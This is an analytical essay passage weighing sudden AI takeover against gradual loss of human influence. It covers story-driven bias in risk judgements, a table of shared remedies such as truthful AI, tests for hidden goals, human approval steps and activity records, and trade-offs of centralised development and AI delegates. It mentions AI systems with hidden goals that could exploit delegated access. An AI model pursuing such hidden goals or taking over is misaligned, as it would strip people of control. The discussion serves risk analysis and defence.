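Bostrom suggested in 2002 that films and novels may bias people's intuitions about these risks by shaping which futures seem realistic, an effect he called good-story bias. Many films show heroes fighting off robots or monsters, but very few show humanity suddenly dying out without warning. He advised readers to give dull scenarios more credence and dramatic ones less.

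Bostrom's advice to correct for a bias towards good stories does not favour gradual scenarios over sudden ones. People may underrate a gradual loss of control through software contracts and staff cuts because it makes a dull story, but Bostrom's own example of a dull scenario was a sudden extinction. The bias leads people to underrate any catastrophe without a good plot, whatever its speed, and at most it shows that they overrate stories with villains and battles. Bostrom also found the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and warned against applying it too readily to existential risks.

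Researchers may also avoid gradual scenarios because it is frustrating to think about a problem with no villain, no single technical fix and no obvious next experiment. They may instead decide that the problem is really misalignment or power concentration, which both have clearer research programmes. That conclusion can be reasonable, and Davidson argues for it openly. But it becomes an excuse for avoiding gradual scenarios if they then work only on the sudden forms of misalignment or power concentration.

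Some biases also favour gradual scenarios. Because these scenarios resemble present life, almost any irritation, such as an addictive app or a bank that no longer answers the telephone, can look like an early symptom. A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. If a scenario needs six independent steps, each with an 80% chance, its overall chance is only 26%. Carlsmith's argument about takeover also has six steps, but he gave each an explicit probability and multiplied them to reach his overall figure. Advocates of the gradual case have mostly stated only an overall figure.

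### Remedies that help with both

Some measures would reduce both kinds of risk. The assessments below are judgements, since nobody has tested the measures against either kind of catastrophe.

| Measure | Effect on a sudden takeover or coup | Effect on a gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI | Makes hidden plans easier to discover | Gives people honest warnings and advice |
| Regular practice at running essential services without AI | Lets a government switch off a system it suspects | Preserves skills and the power to overrule AI |
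| Human approval at set steps | Can stop a dangerous action | Keeps people used to making decisions |
| Records of what AI systems do and decide | May reveal unauthorised activity | Shows how far people have delegated |
| Tests for hidden goals | Among the most important defences | Little help if the systems have no hidden goals |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Little help | Could replace some lost wages |

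Ranking takeover and gradual loss separately can undervalue measures that help with both. Suppose the best project against takeover scores 0.010 against that risk and zero against gradual loss, while regular practice at working without AI scores 0.006 against each. The practice ranks lower for preventing takeover, but its total of 0.012 makes it the better choice overall.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures aimed mainly at the gradual risk, including faster and more representative democratic processes, limits on what AI may own or decide, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because a limit that costs companies a lot of money gives them a strong reason to evade it. They therefore also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human values, though nobody yet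 knows what a successful result would look like.

Saeri and colleagues likewise doubt that safety teams at AI companies can solve problems caused by market structure. They assign these problems to competition policy, labour protection and government. Economists and political scientists could therefore work on gradual outcomes without taking many people away from technical research on takeover.

Other remedies reduce one risk but increase another. Putting all advanced AI development under one international project could end the race that makes developers careless, but whoever controlled the project would have enormous power, as in Hadshar's story of Apex. Dividing AI development among many companies would reduce that danger but make the race worse. AI delegates could help citizens keep up with corporations, but the delegates would need access to people's money, messages and votes, and that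 access would be very useful to a system with hidden goals.

The speed of AI development raises a similar conflict. Bostrom argued in 2002 that getting superintelligence early was desirable, because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology. Faster development could shorten the world's exposure to those weapons. But it would also give schools, courts and parliaments less time to adapt to AI, and slow adaptation is one of the main reasons to expect a gradual loss of human influence.
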